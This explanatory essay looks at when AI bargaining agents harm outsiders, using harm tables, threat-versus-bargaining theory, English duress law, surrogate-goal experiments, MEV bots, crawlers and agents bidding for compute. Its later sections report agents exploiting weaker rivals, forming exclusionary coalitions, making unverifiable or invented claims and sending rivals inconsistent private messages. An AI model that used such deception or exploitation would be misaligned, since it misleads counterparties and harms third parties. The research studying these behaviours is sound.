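It helps to start from what the move uses up or blocks and ask who would otherwise have had it, because it is easy to list only the parties who are visible in the dispute. Alder's agent exchanges messages with the terminal and perhaps with Birch's agent, but never hears from the shippers. For the decoys, this question leads to the ten shippers and to the crews who wait for trucks that never come. If each no-show costs the terminal $5 in idle labour, the terminal's +10 becomes −40 and the total falls to −180.

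Often the agent will not know who the outsiders are or whether they exist, and it should then enter an estimate. If there is an even chance that a shipper wanted each afternoon slot, the expected loss is $75 and the total is −$55. Leaving the cell blank is the same as entering zero, which is nearly always too low.

Double counting losses makes a move look worse than it is. The $10 in no-show charges is already counted in Alder's +30, and the terminal receives it, so it should not appear again as waste. Double counting is harder to spot when people pass losses on to one another. Suppose each shipper's $15 loss includes a $5 penalty paid to a customer for late delivery, and the delay costs that customer $5. The customer breaks even, so the combined loss is $15, but adding the customer's $5 to the shipper's $15 would make it $20. Recording every payment as a minus for the payer and a plus for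 the recipient prevents this error.

The choice of baseline gives an agent the most room to be self-serving, because it can change the result even when every number is correct. Birch loses nothing in any of the three moves if its losses are measured from the start of the day, before anyone had bid. Threats need particular care, since a threat can itself change what a rival expects to happen without a deal. An agent can also leave out an option. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its own driver. Swerving left him better off than doing nothing and crashing would have, but worse off than if the car had alerted him in time to steer clear, which he claims it could have done. Alder's agent makes the same omission if it compares winning the slot with losing it and never considers sharing the window.

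The simple formula can miss a harm that somebody else would have caused anyway. If another firm's software would have taken the ten afternoon slots a minute later, the shippers would have missed the ship whatever Alder did, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a thief takes $1 from a man just before a better thief can take $2. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the first thief has left him $1 better off. They solve this by holding the second thief's actual behavior fixed. The second thief took nothing, so the harm is $1. They don't recommend this in every case, because some acts are meant to prevent something worse. Alder's agent has no such purpose when it books the slots, so its table should leave the other firm's software out of the baseline and attribute the full $150 of harm to Alder's move.

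## Telling a destructive threat from hard bargaining

The baseline is hardest to determine when the move is a threat. Suppose Alder holds the morning slot and Birch wants to share it. Alder's agent could tell Birch to pay $40 or look for another slot. It could also tell Birch to pay $40 or Alder will fill the afternoon with decoy bookings. Both alternatives are unpleasant, and Birch may pay in either case. Refusing the first demand leaves Birch where it would have been if it had never asked, but if it refuses the second, it can't return its empty container and ten small shippers miss their ship.

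A *destructive threat* is a conditional commitment to do something that would leave the other side, or an outsider, worse off than if the parties had never dealt with each other. *Hard bargaining* means pressing for a larger share by refusing, delaying or threatening to walk away. The difference doesn't depend on how politely an agent speaks or how much it demands. An agent that rudely demands 95 percent of the surplus is still only bargaining hard if all it threatens to do is walk away.

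### Commitment and the baseline

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. If Alder's agent can prove that it can't accept less than $40, Birch has to pay $40 or go without. Schelling also distinguished a threat, which commits the speaker to an act he would rather not perform when the time comes, from a warning, which only reports what he would do anyway.

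AI agents may be able to make commitments that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that credibly report what they demand and what each will do if bargaining fails, "such as leaving the resource alone, or initiating conflict". Committing to start a conflict is a destructive threat, while committing to leave the resource alone is hard bargaining. The commitments can also be conditional, as in one example where an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. If one agent commits to demanding 50 percent and the other 70, they reach no deal and both do what they said they would.

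Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats helps to settle what "never dealt" means. The baseline is what the agent would have done if it had wanted nothing from the other side. Suppose Alder says it will start running trucks on Birch's best route unless Birch gives up the slot. If the route would make money for Alder anyway, this is a warning, and the baseline already includes Alder's trucks on that route. If Alder would lose money on every trip, its only reason to go is to punish Birch, and the threat is destructive.

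Philosophers have argued about this baseline for more than fifty years. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces most of the recent work to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which compares a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. In one of Nozick's cases, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the man or own him. Nozick used whichever of these baselines the recipient prefers, which makes the slave's case a threat.

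Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead. The "never dealt" baseline is similar because it excludes the threatening party's demands.

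But subtraction alone allows too much. Imagine a boat owner who finds a swimmer in trouble and asks for $10,000 to pull him out. Leaving the swimmer to drown makes him no worse off than if the owner had never come along. Most people would still call the demand a threat, because the owner owes the swimmer a rescue. In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer set the baseline partly by such moral claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful and let the choice depend on what is at issue.

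Commercial agents rarely deal with people whose lives are in danger, but they often deal with parties to whom their principals already owe something. In one English case, a small firm called Kafco had a contract to supply baskets to Woolworths stores, and the haulier Atlas Express had agreed to deliver them. Atlas then found that it had underestimated the size of the cartons. In November 1986 it sent an empty truck and a letter in which it threatened to take the truck away empty unless Kafco agreed to a higher charge. Kafco signed because it would have gone broke without the Woolworths contract, and the court later held that it had acted under duress. Atlas was already obliged to deliver the baskets, so withdrawing the truck would have broken an agreement rather than just ended a negotiation.

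The test's baseline must therefore also include whatever the threatening side already owes. An agent could easily abuse this by deciding that its principal owes very little, so it makes sense to count only obligations that somebody else can check, such as contracts, the law and the terminal's published terms. *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions that some defenders of a moral baseline would also include what is best overall, which would give an agent far too much discretion. Published terms bind both sides. A no-show charge leaves a trucker worse off than if he had never used the terminal, but he accepted the charge when he booked, so a terminal that enforces it isn't making a destructive threat.

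### How a threat changes the split

John Nash's bargaining model shows why an agent would want to make such threats. In the model, two parties agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. When they can divide money freely, each ends up with its no-deal payoff plus half of what remains.

Let A and B bargain over a surplus of 100, with nothing for either if they fail. Each gets 50. Now A commits, if there is no deal, to an act that costs A 5 and B 45. The no-deal payoffs become −5 and −45, so a deal is worth 150 more to the pair than no deal, and each gets 75 of that. A ends up with −5 + 75 = 70 and B with −45 + 75 = 30. In general, if the act costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, then

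A's share = 50 + (*b* − *a*) / 2

so a threat pays whenever it would hurt B more than A. Damage to outsiders does not appear in the formula, which means that an agent bargaining this way has no reason to choose a threat that spares them.

If the threat always works, A gains 20 and B loses 20. Completed deals alone would look like a pure transfer, because A never has to carry out the act. In practice threats sometimes fail, because B may not believe A or may have made a commitment of its own. Suppose the threat fails one time in ten, and A then carries it out, causing 60 in damage to outsiders. On average, A gets 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 5 = 62.5, B gets 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 45 = 22.5, and outsiders lose 0.1 × 60 = 6.

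The table compares this with two other cases. In one, A finds another deal worth 40 to it and threatens only to take that deal. In the other, B answers A's threat with an equal one, so if bargaining fails, A and B each lose 50 and outsiders lose 120. The figures are average changes from a guaranteed 50/50 deal, assuming bargaining fails one time in ten.

| Pressure | Split if they agree | A | B | Outsiders | Total |
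|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has another deal worth 40 | 70/30 | +17 | −23 | 0 | −6 |
| A threatens the harmful act | 70/30 | +12.5 | −27.5 | −6 | −21 |
| Both threaten harmful acts | 50/50 | −10 | −10 | −12 | −32 |

A gets the same 70/30 split from having another deal available as from making the destructive threat, so a tester can't tell from the split alone which of the two an agent used. The difference appears only when bargaining fails. B also does better by threatening back, losing 10 on average instead of 27.5, although both sides would then be better off if neither had threatened.

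A will not give up its threat just because it sometimes fails. It comes out ahead as long as the threat fails less than about 27 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 25 percent, A still gains 1.25 on average while everyone together loses 52.5. (The failure rates are assumptions. In Nash's model both sides know each other's payoffs and always reach a deal, so the model cannot supply them.)

### Lawsuits, secrets and supplies

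A lawsuit always leaves the defendant worse off than if nobody had sued, so a crude version of the test would forbid any threat to sue. Suppose Alder claims that a Birch truck scraped its trailer, and a lawsuit would cost Alder $1,000 to bring and Birch $3,000 to defend. If Alder invented the scrape, it is making a destructive threat, but the formula still predicts that Birch will pay $1,000 to settle, half the difference between their costs. The threat also fits Schelling's definition, because Alder would lose $1,000 by suing and has to convince Birch that it would sue anyway.

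If the scrape is real and the repair costs $5,000, Birch already owes the money. Alder can threaten to sue without making a destructive threat, because Birch would face legal costs only by refusing to pay. This depends on whether the claim is valid, so an agent should record the evidence and the amount before it makes the demand. A language model can write a plausible letter for almost any claim, so the letter is not evidence that Birch owes anything.

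Blackmail with true facts is harder to classify. Suppose Birch's brakes really are bad, and Alder's agent offers to keep quiet if Birch gives up the morning slot. If the agent would otherwise have said nothing, reporting the brakes makes Birch worse off than the baseline, so the threat is destructive. But carrying it out would help outsiders by taking a dangerous truck off the road. If the agent would have reported the brakes anyway, its proposal counts as an offer, because it gives Birch a way to prevent the report. In both cases, other drivers bear the risk if Birch accepts.

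The agent therefore has to work out the effect on outsiders twice, once for the threat being carried out and once for the rival giving in. English judges reached a related conclusion. Gatehouse Chambers' *The final word on lawful act duress* quotes Lord Scarman's remark that blackmail is often a demand backed by a threat to do something lawful, such as reporting a crime to the police. Scarman relied on a 1937 judgment by Lord Atkin, who said that a person has to justify the demand, not the threat. Bad brakes give Alder no claim to Birch's slot, so Alder's agent should decide on the merits whether to report them and should not offer to stay silent in exchange for the slot.

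The last case is a supply that the other side has come to depend on. Suppose Birch has rented trailers from Alder for years and sold its own, and Alder's agent now threatens to end the rentals unless Birch pays 20 percent more. If the firms had never dealt, Birch would still own its trailers. Taken literally, the test would therefore stop Alder from ever ending a long relationship, and firms would become reluctant to begin one. A better question is what Alder owes Birch now. If the contract requires a month's notice and Alder gives it, Birch accepted that risk when it sold the trailers. But if Alder encouraged Birch to sell them so that it could raise the price later, giving notice doesn't seem enough to justify the threat.

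### Lawful pressure in English law

The UK Supreme Court considered the supply case in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (PIAC) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a small family-owned travel agency that sold almost nothing except tickets to and from Pakistan, and PIAC was the only airline flying the route. Several agents claimed that PIAC owed them commission. In September 2012 PIAC cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, both of which its contract allowed. Losing the tickets would have put the agency out of business, so it signed a new agreement that gave up its claims for past commission. It later sued for the commission, arguing that it had signed under duress.

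Someone who wants to escape a contract on the ground of economic duress has to show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused them to sign, and that they had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel and PIAC disagreed only about whether PIAC's pressure was illegitimate. All five judges held that a threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate, but they all ruled against Times Travel.

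Lord Hodge, writing for four of the justices, found that English courts had recognised lawful act duress in two situations. In one, a party exploits its knowledge of a crime by the other party or someone close to them. In the other, a party that has exposed itself to a claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable, then forces them to drop the claim. PIAC's conduct was not reprehensible in this sense. JD Supra quotes the court describing it as "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" that exploited a monopoly supplier's position.

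Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different rule. He would treat a lawful threat as illegitimate if the threatening party both deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and made its demand in bad faith, meaning that it did not genuinely believe that it was owed the money or had a defence to the claim. PIAC genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission, so Times Travel lost under this rule too. A court had reasoned similarly in 1993, when the tobacco company Gallaher sincerely but wrongly demanded payment for stolen cigarettes and threatened to withdraw a customer's credit.

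The law firm Hausfeld, in *Supreme Court curtails the scope of economic duress* (2021), called the judgment clear but "disappointingly conservative", because the majority declined to give a principle for extending the doctrine even to demands made in bad faith. This narrowness makes the doctrine a poor guide for a harm-avoidance rule. Lord Hodge expected courts to find this kind of duress only rarely in commercial negotiation, so a court may uphold a contract that a destructive threat produced. The doctrine also protects only the party that signed the contract, so it would not help ten shippers who miss their ship while Alder and Birch fight.

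Lord Burrows's condition about vulnerability is more useful here, because an agent can check it against its own record of actions. If Alder's agent took the 1 AM slot to make Birch more desperate for the morning, that will appear in the booking log. The good-faith condition is harder to apply, because Alder doesn't claim to be owed anything when it asks for a higher price, so there may be no belief to examine.

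### Threats against a harmless substitute

A rule that stops Alder's agent from making destructive threats does nothing about the threats it receives. For those, researchers have proposed *surrogate goals*. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on negative advertisements can instead threaten to burn $100, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the money burns and the principal loses nothing.

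A surrogate goal limits the damage from failed threats but leaves successful ones as profitable as before. In the Nash example, A would threaten to burn 5 of its own money, and B's agent would respond as if B would lose 45 from the act. The split is still 70/30. But when the threat fails, B gets 0 instead of −45 and the outsiders are unharmed, so the average total loss falls from 21 to 10.5. B still loses 23 on average from the extortion.

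The idea works only if the agent treats the substitute like the original. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to achieve this. The simplest was a prompt with an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, in which a model was trained on further examples to answer threats of money-burning the way it answered ordinary threats. The third used three separate requests, in which the model first checked whether a text contained a money-burning threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten text without seeing the original. The fourth used the same three steps with a model specially trained for the rewriting.

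They tested these methods on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

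For their main measure, Oesterheld and colleagues took the difference between the altered agent's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and the original agent's chance of giving in to the ordinary one, squared it, and averaged it over the scenarios. They sampled each scenario 20 times and subtracted the variance that chance alone would produce. Without this correction, two agents that each have a 50% chance of giving in would show an average squared difference of 0.025, which looks like a difference of about 16 percentage points.

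Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason in writing and by more than 10 when it could not. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, fine-tuning and the three-step method had almost no effect, while the simple prompt sometimes lowered scores.

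These results come from old models. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the model refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experimenters had to write a long prompt to get more varied and sensible behavior before testing. A current agent may not have either habit, but both are easy to check.

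That prompt also shows how easy it is to confuse effective threats with harmful ones. Its examples of threats worth giving in to include a kidnapper's ransom demand and an employee's threat to resign and take inside knowledge to a competitor unless she gets a raise. Both may work, but resigning is ordinary hard bargaining unless the employee also means to betray secrets she has agreed to keep. An agent that used such a list to learn which threats to avoid making would wrongly treat the two alike.

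The tests also left out much of what makes threats difficult. The agent could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent chose which threat to make. A threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal, and even then has no reason to target it if both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to ordinary threats, which could backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) finds a further drawback when the two sides don't know each other's circumstances. To be fairly sure that threateners target the surrogate goal, the principal has to make doing so more attractive to them, and so loses bargaining power.

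### Whether stronger agents take more

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable agents have less need for pressure because they find deals that leave everyone better off. The study ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In groups of up to ten, agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. The study varied how far the agents' interests conflicted and measured capability mainly by Elo rating, a score based on which chatbot's answers people prefer.

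More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models. Choosing a stronger agent therefore doesn't guarantee that both sides benefit. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that under strong competition, results did not improve steadily with capability.

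A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses "exploitative" narrowly, to describe an agent that gets more than a fair benchmark. For items and treaties the benchmark is Nash's bargaining solution, and for shared projects it is a rule under which each party pays according to how much it benefits. An exploitative agent in this sense may have made a threat, but it may also have made better offers or faced a careless opponent. The studies are therefore good evidence that stronger agents shift surplus towards themselves, but much weaker evidence that they do so destructively. The studies also disagree somewhat about treaties. The thesis finds some of the strongest signs of exploitation there, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues find that treaty bargaining is more robust to gaps in capability than the other games.

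An agent's bargaining results depend on more than its general capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model, trained specifically to bargain, that extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger general models did. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain deals, which company made a model was a better predictor of who gained surplus than the model's capability rank. Anyone who wants to know how hard an agent will press a rival should measure it directly, and again after any further training.

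Liang and Xu also measured how much surplus hard bargaining wastes. Their agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay wasted 21 to 34 percent of the available surplus, at least as much as the 21 out of 100 lost to the destructive threat in the Nash example. The strongest influence on the split was how patient the prompt told an agent to be, regardless of how much its principal actually lost from delay. A deployer can change that instruction for free, but the best setting varied with the agent's role and the model.

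A harm-avoidance rule still doesn't have to cover this waste, because either side can end it by accepting the other's offer. It should cover the waste if the parties hold something that outsiders need while they haggle. If Alder and Birch spend the morning arguing over how to split a dock window, the dock sits idle when another trucker could have used it.

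## Judging a bidding war

A high bid for a dock usually just moves money from the bidder to the terminal, whereas leaving the dock idle hurts everyone who wanted to use it. Most cases can be judged by who receives the money or effort that the rivals spend and whether the contest uses something outsiders need. If a seller receives the money and nobody outside the contest loses access to anything, the bidding war is a transfer, however high the bids go. Value is lost if the money pays for effort that only helps one rival beat the other, or if the contest crowds out people who have no part in it.

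### Who pays in each kind of contest

In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, and the seller receives the payment. If a slot is worth $100 to both Alder and Birch, they bid each other up to about $100, and the terminal ends up with the whole surplus. (In a price war between sellers, the customers get the money.)

In an *all-pay contest*, every competitor pays, whether or not it wins. An architecture competition is one example, since the losers don't get back the hours they spent drawing up plans. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each commit a sum without seeing the other's, and the larger sum wins a prize worth 100. Any predictable bid is a mistake, because the rival can beat it by a dollar. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its plan, each picks a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time,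 so it earns 30 on average, the same as it costs. On average, each firm spends 50 and together they spend the full value of the prize.

A *war of attrition* is a contest in which the rivals keep incurring losses until one of them gives up. The biologist John Maynard Smith used it in the 1970s to explain why animals display at each other until one walks away. If an Alder truck and a Birch truck block the terminal gate and neither will back up, both firms, including the eventual winner, lose more with every hour of the standoff. When the rivals are equal, their combined losses again average the full value of the prize. The drivers stuck behind them also lose time, although they have nothing to win.

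In the *dollar auction*, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Say Birch has bid 90 cents and Alder 95. If Birch stops, it loses 90 cents, but if it bids $1.00 and Alder stops, it breaks even. Alder would then lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if it bids $1.05 and Birch stops. The same reasoning applies at $2 and at $5. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. The auctioneer receives all of the money, so even this escalation is a transfer. Alder has good reason to forbid its agent to play, but the ban would protect Alder, not outsiders.

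Gordon Tullock's 1980 model covers contests in which spending more improves a rival's chances but guarantees nothing. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one rival spends *x* and everybody together spends *X*, that rival's expected profit from a prize worth *V* is

*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it keeps spending until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² falls to 1. With *n* equal rivals *X* is *nx*, and solving for *x* gives

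*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

When the prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Four spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total, and ten spend 9 each, or 90 in total. As more rivals join, each spends less, but the total rises towards the value of the prize.

| Contest between two rivals for a prize worth 100 to each | Who pays | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | The winner | 100 |
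| Tullock contest | Both | 50 |
| All-pay contest, larger sum wins | Both | 100 |
| War of attrition | Both, until one gives up | 100 |

How much rivals spend is a poor guide to harm. The ordinary auction costs them as much as anything else in the table, but it wastes nothing. A charity raffle is a Tullock contest, because a person's chance of winning equals her share of the tickets. If two people spend a total of $50 on tickets for a $100 hamper, the charity receives the $50, so that money isn't wasted either.

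Now suppose Alder and Birch spend $50,000 on lobbyists to win an exclusive permit worth $100,000. This spending is wasteful even though the lobbyists receive the money, because they could have spent those weeks on something useful. The terminal gives up nothing extra when a slot sells for $81 instead of $60, so the additional $21 is a transfer. To tell a transfer from waste, it helps to ask what the recipient used up to earn the payment.

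People tend to spend more than these models predict. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, covered 30 laboratory experiments and found median spending 72 percent above the predicted level. Applied to the Tullock example, that would raise the total from 50 to 86 for two rivals and from 75 to 129 for four, which is more than the prize is worth. (This is only a rough illustration, since the experiments differed in design.)

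One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, around 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. A software agent may have no taste for winning, but a developer could easily create that taste by training the agent to win contests when its goal should be profit.

### Races between trading firms

When a share price moves on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first firm to reach them makes a profit. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They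 made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move, and the average race was worth only half a tick. Across the world's stock markets, though, the races are worth an estimated $5 billion a year. That money is a transfer from traders whose offers were out of date. These traders protect themselves by offering everybody slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the difference at about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

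The waste is what the firms spend to be first. In an earlier paper, Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable's owner collected fees, but the labor and materials went into a head start that lasted only until somebody built a faster link. If six equal firms competed for $5 billion as in Tullock's model, they would spend about $4.2 billion in total. The real figure could be far lower, because the firms aren't equal and fast connections have other uses.

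Some economists dispute that the races are pure waste. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), a study of trading bots, describes as controversial the view that they are a zero-sum game. Quick trading does keep prices on different exchanges in line, but it is hard to see who benefits from having them in line a few millionths of a second sooner.

### From bids to spam on blockchains

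The bots that Daian and colleagues studied traded on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger kept by a network of computers). They chased similar profits, but they could pay to go first. Senders set a fee for each transaction. Miners, who at the time gathered transactions into a new block about every 15 seconds, usually put the transactions with the highest fees first.

In November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. Two bots detected that they could make about $267 from the error. One sent 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other sent 43 in 12.1 seconds. The contest was over after about five seconds, and the winner paid a fee of $5.13. The loser also paid, because miners charge for failed transactions, but at the recorded prices its fee comes to about $1.50. The bots kept raising their bids for almost nine more seconds, apparently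 without detecting that the contest had ended. If the last bid had won and used as much computing as the real winner's, it would have cost about $340, well over the $267 at stake.

The miners therefore received less than 3 percent of the money the bots were competing for, and even that was a transfer. The person who made the mistake supplied the rest. Daian and colleagues quote people who publicly pleaded with one of the bots to return their money, including a self-described single parent, though nobody could verify the stories. Across almost 139,000 trades of this kind, most of them uncontested, the winning bot kept a median of 65 percent of the revenue.

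Outsiders were still at risk. Daian and colleagues argue that large enough fees could make it profitable for miners to rewrite recent blocks and collect the money again, which would make everyone's transactions less secure. A payment to a seller can therefore harm outsiders by giving the seller a reason to break a system that others rely on.

The contest later changed form on Base and OP Mainnet, cheaper networks that run on top of Ethereum. Such networks usually hide pending transactions so that bots can't jump ahead of ordinary users. But this also stopped bots from seeing an opportunity in advance and bidding for the place right behind it. Instead, they began sending large numbers of small programs that check prices and trade only if there is a profit.

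*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, a 2025 report from Flashbots, which designs trading systems for blockchains, describes one such bot. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) The bot failed about 350 times for every success, and the successful trade in the example earned it 12 cents. Together, those attempts used around 132 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computing work. The same kind of trade can take as little as 200,000 gas. Nearly all of the difference is waste, and it affects others besides the bots, because every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger has to run the failed attempts too.

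Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base added 11 million gas per second of capacity, and spam used almost all of it. On OP Mainnet, spam bots used about 57 percent of the gas and paid about 9 percent of the fees. Spam raised fees for ordinary users, though they often still paid only around a cent.

Estimates of how much capacity the bots take vary by network and by study. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51 percent of gas on Base and 55 percent on Optimism to this kind of trading in early 2025, but only 7 percent on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used around a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025. Flashbots also has an interest here, since it is building the auctions it recommends as a solution. Even the lower estimate for Base is a large share of capacity for programs that mostly do nothing.

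Hiding the queue protected users from one kind of harm, but it also stopped the bots from competing with money, so they competed by sending more requests. A harm-avoidance rule against ever outbidding a rival could have the same effect if an agent can still win that way.

### Crawlers on free websites

A website that is free to read has no price that rises with demand. AI companies collect material from such sites with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, and each company gains from taking as much as it can. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that bandwidth use has grown 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots. The crawlers also visit the foundation's bug tracker and the site where its programmers review code.

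Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots account for at least 65 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of page views. Human readers mostly open popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres at a higher cost. Engineers repeatedly had to block crawlers to prevent problems for readers.

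Much of this load is avoidable. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Wikipedia offers bulk downloads, so a startup has "really no excuse" for crawling it. A company that used the downloads would get much the same material, at least for text, and leave the capacity for readers.

Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention crawlers that accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that resembled a deliberate attack.

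Willis and colleagues also tested how a habit of taking too much might spread. In one of their games, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. If everyone harvests with restraint, they take half the stock and it grows back by the next round, but if everyone harvests intensively even once, the stock is gone for good. Three language models wrote strategies for this game and two others, with instructions to serve either the group or themselves. In a simulated population of 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more, the selfish strategies took over in larger groups, and total earnings ended up low.

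The models were small and cheap, and the losses fell on the players themselves, so the result is better evidence about why crawlers start taking more than about how they harm readers. It does suggest that a developer can't count on agents to learn restraint from competition.

### Coding agents that bid for computer time

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents competed for time on a shared computer. Each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, and could run and test code only on that computer, which served one agent at a time. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid with, and no turn could last longer than five minutes. The clock stopped while the agents negotiated but ran while they waited in the queue.

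In each round, an agent stated which place in the queue it wanted, for how long, and how much it would pay. It could then send private messages to its rivals, and at the end each agent voted on the order. The agents had instructions to rank one another mainly by price. Every agent that got a place paid its own bid, even for last place, and those that stayed out paid nothing. Nobody received the credits, and each agent got a new budget for the next task. The bids themselves therefore wasted nothing, but a bad result wasted time.

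Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of agents at work, from eight models. The four strongest models formed coalitions, in which two agents explicitly agreed to support each other in later rounds. This happened in 27 percent of rounds with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and in 14 percent with Claude Opus 5. It never happened with the smaller models, and it vanished when GLM-5.3 lost its memory of earlier rounds. Some coalitions shut out a rival by giving a partner the better place although the rival's request was much the same. The rate was 6 percent of rounds for GLM-5.2, 3 percent for Kimi K3 and 2 percent for Opus 5. (Language models did the classifying, so percentages this small are rough.)

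The agents also made claims that their rivals could not check. An agent that was bound to lose on price might describe its low place as a concession, though it gave up nothing. In one round, an agent that had bid 300 gave up first place to a rival that had bid 250 and claimed to have 0.7 seconds to spare before its deadline. Deadlines were private, so the higher bidder could not verify this. If the claim was true, the concession saved the rival's turn with little loss. But an agent that learns that such claims work has a reason to invent them. Outright double-dealing, in which an agent privately gave rivals inconsistent information to stop them from working together, occurred in fewer than 1 percent of GLM-5.2's rounds.

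Towards the end of a run, the coalitions tended to break down into bidding wars. The median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last with GLM-5.3, and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3. Bidding more near the end may have been sensible, since leftover credits are worthless once a task ends. When Kumar and colleagues gave one agent 500 extra credits, it won 73 percent of the rounds it entered with GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 34 percent with GLM-5.3, because the GLM-5.3 agent spent most of its credits early.

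It is less clear who lost. No single agent dominated when budgets were equal. In the three models with published figures, the most successful agent came first in 25 to 28 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for an equal share among five. Agents that were short of time seem to have done worst. With GLM-5.3, they bid 101 credits to the others' 46 on the first task, but 70 to the others' 225 by the third, perhaps because they had concluded they couldn't finish. One agent complained in a message that it had spent over 1,000 seconds of the previous task in the queue, which would be at least two thirds of its time, and had finished with "0% test coverage". However, it was arguing for a better place in the queue at the time.

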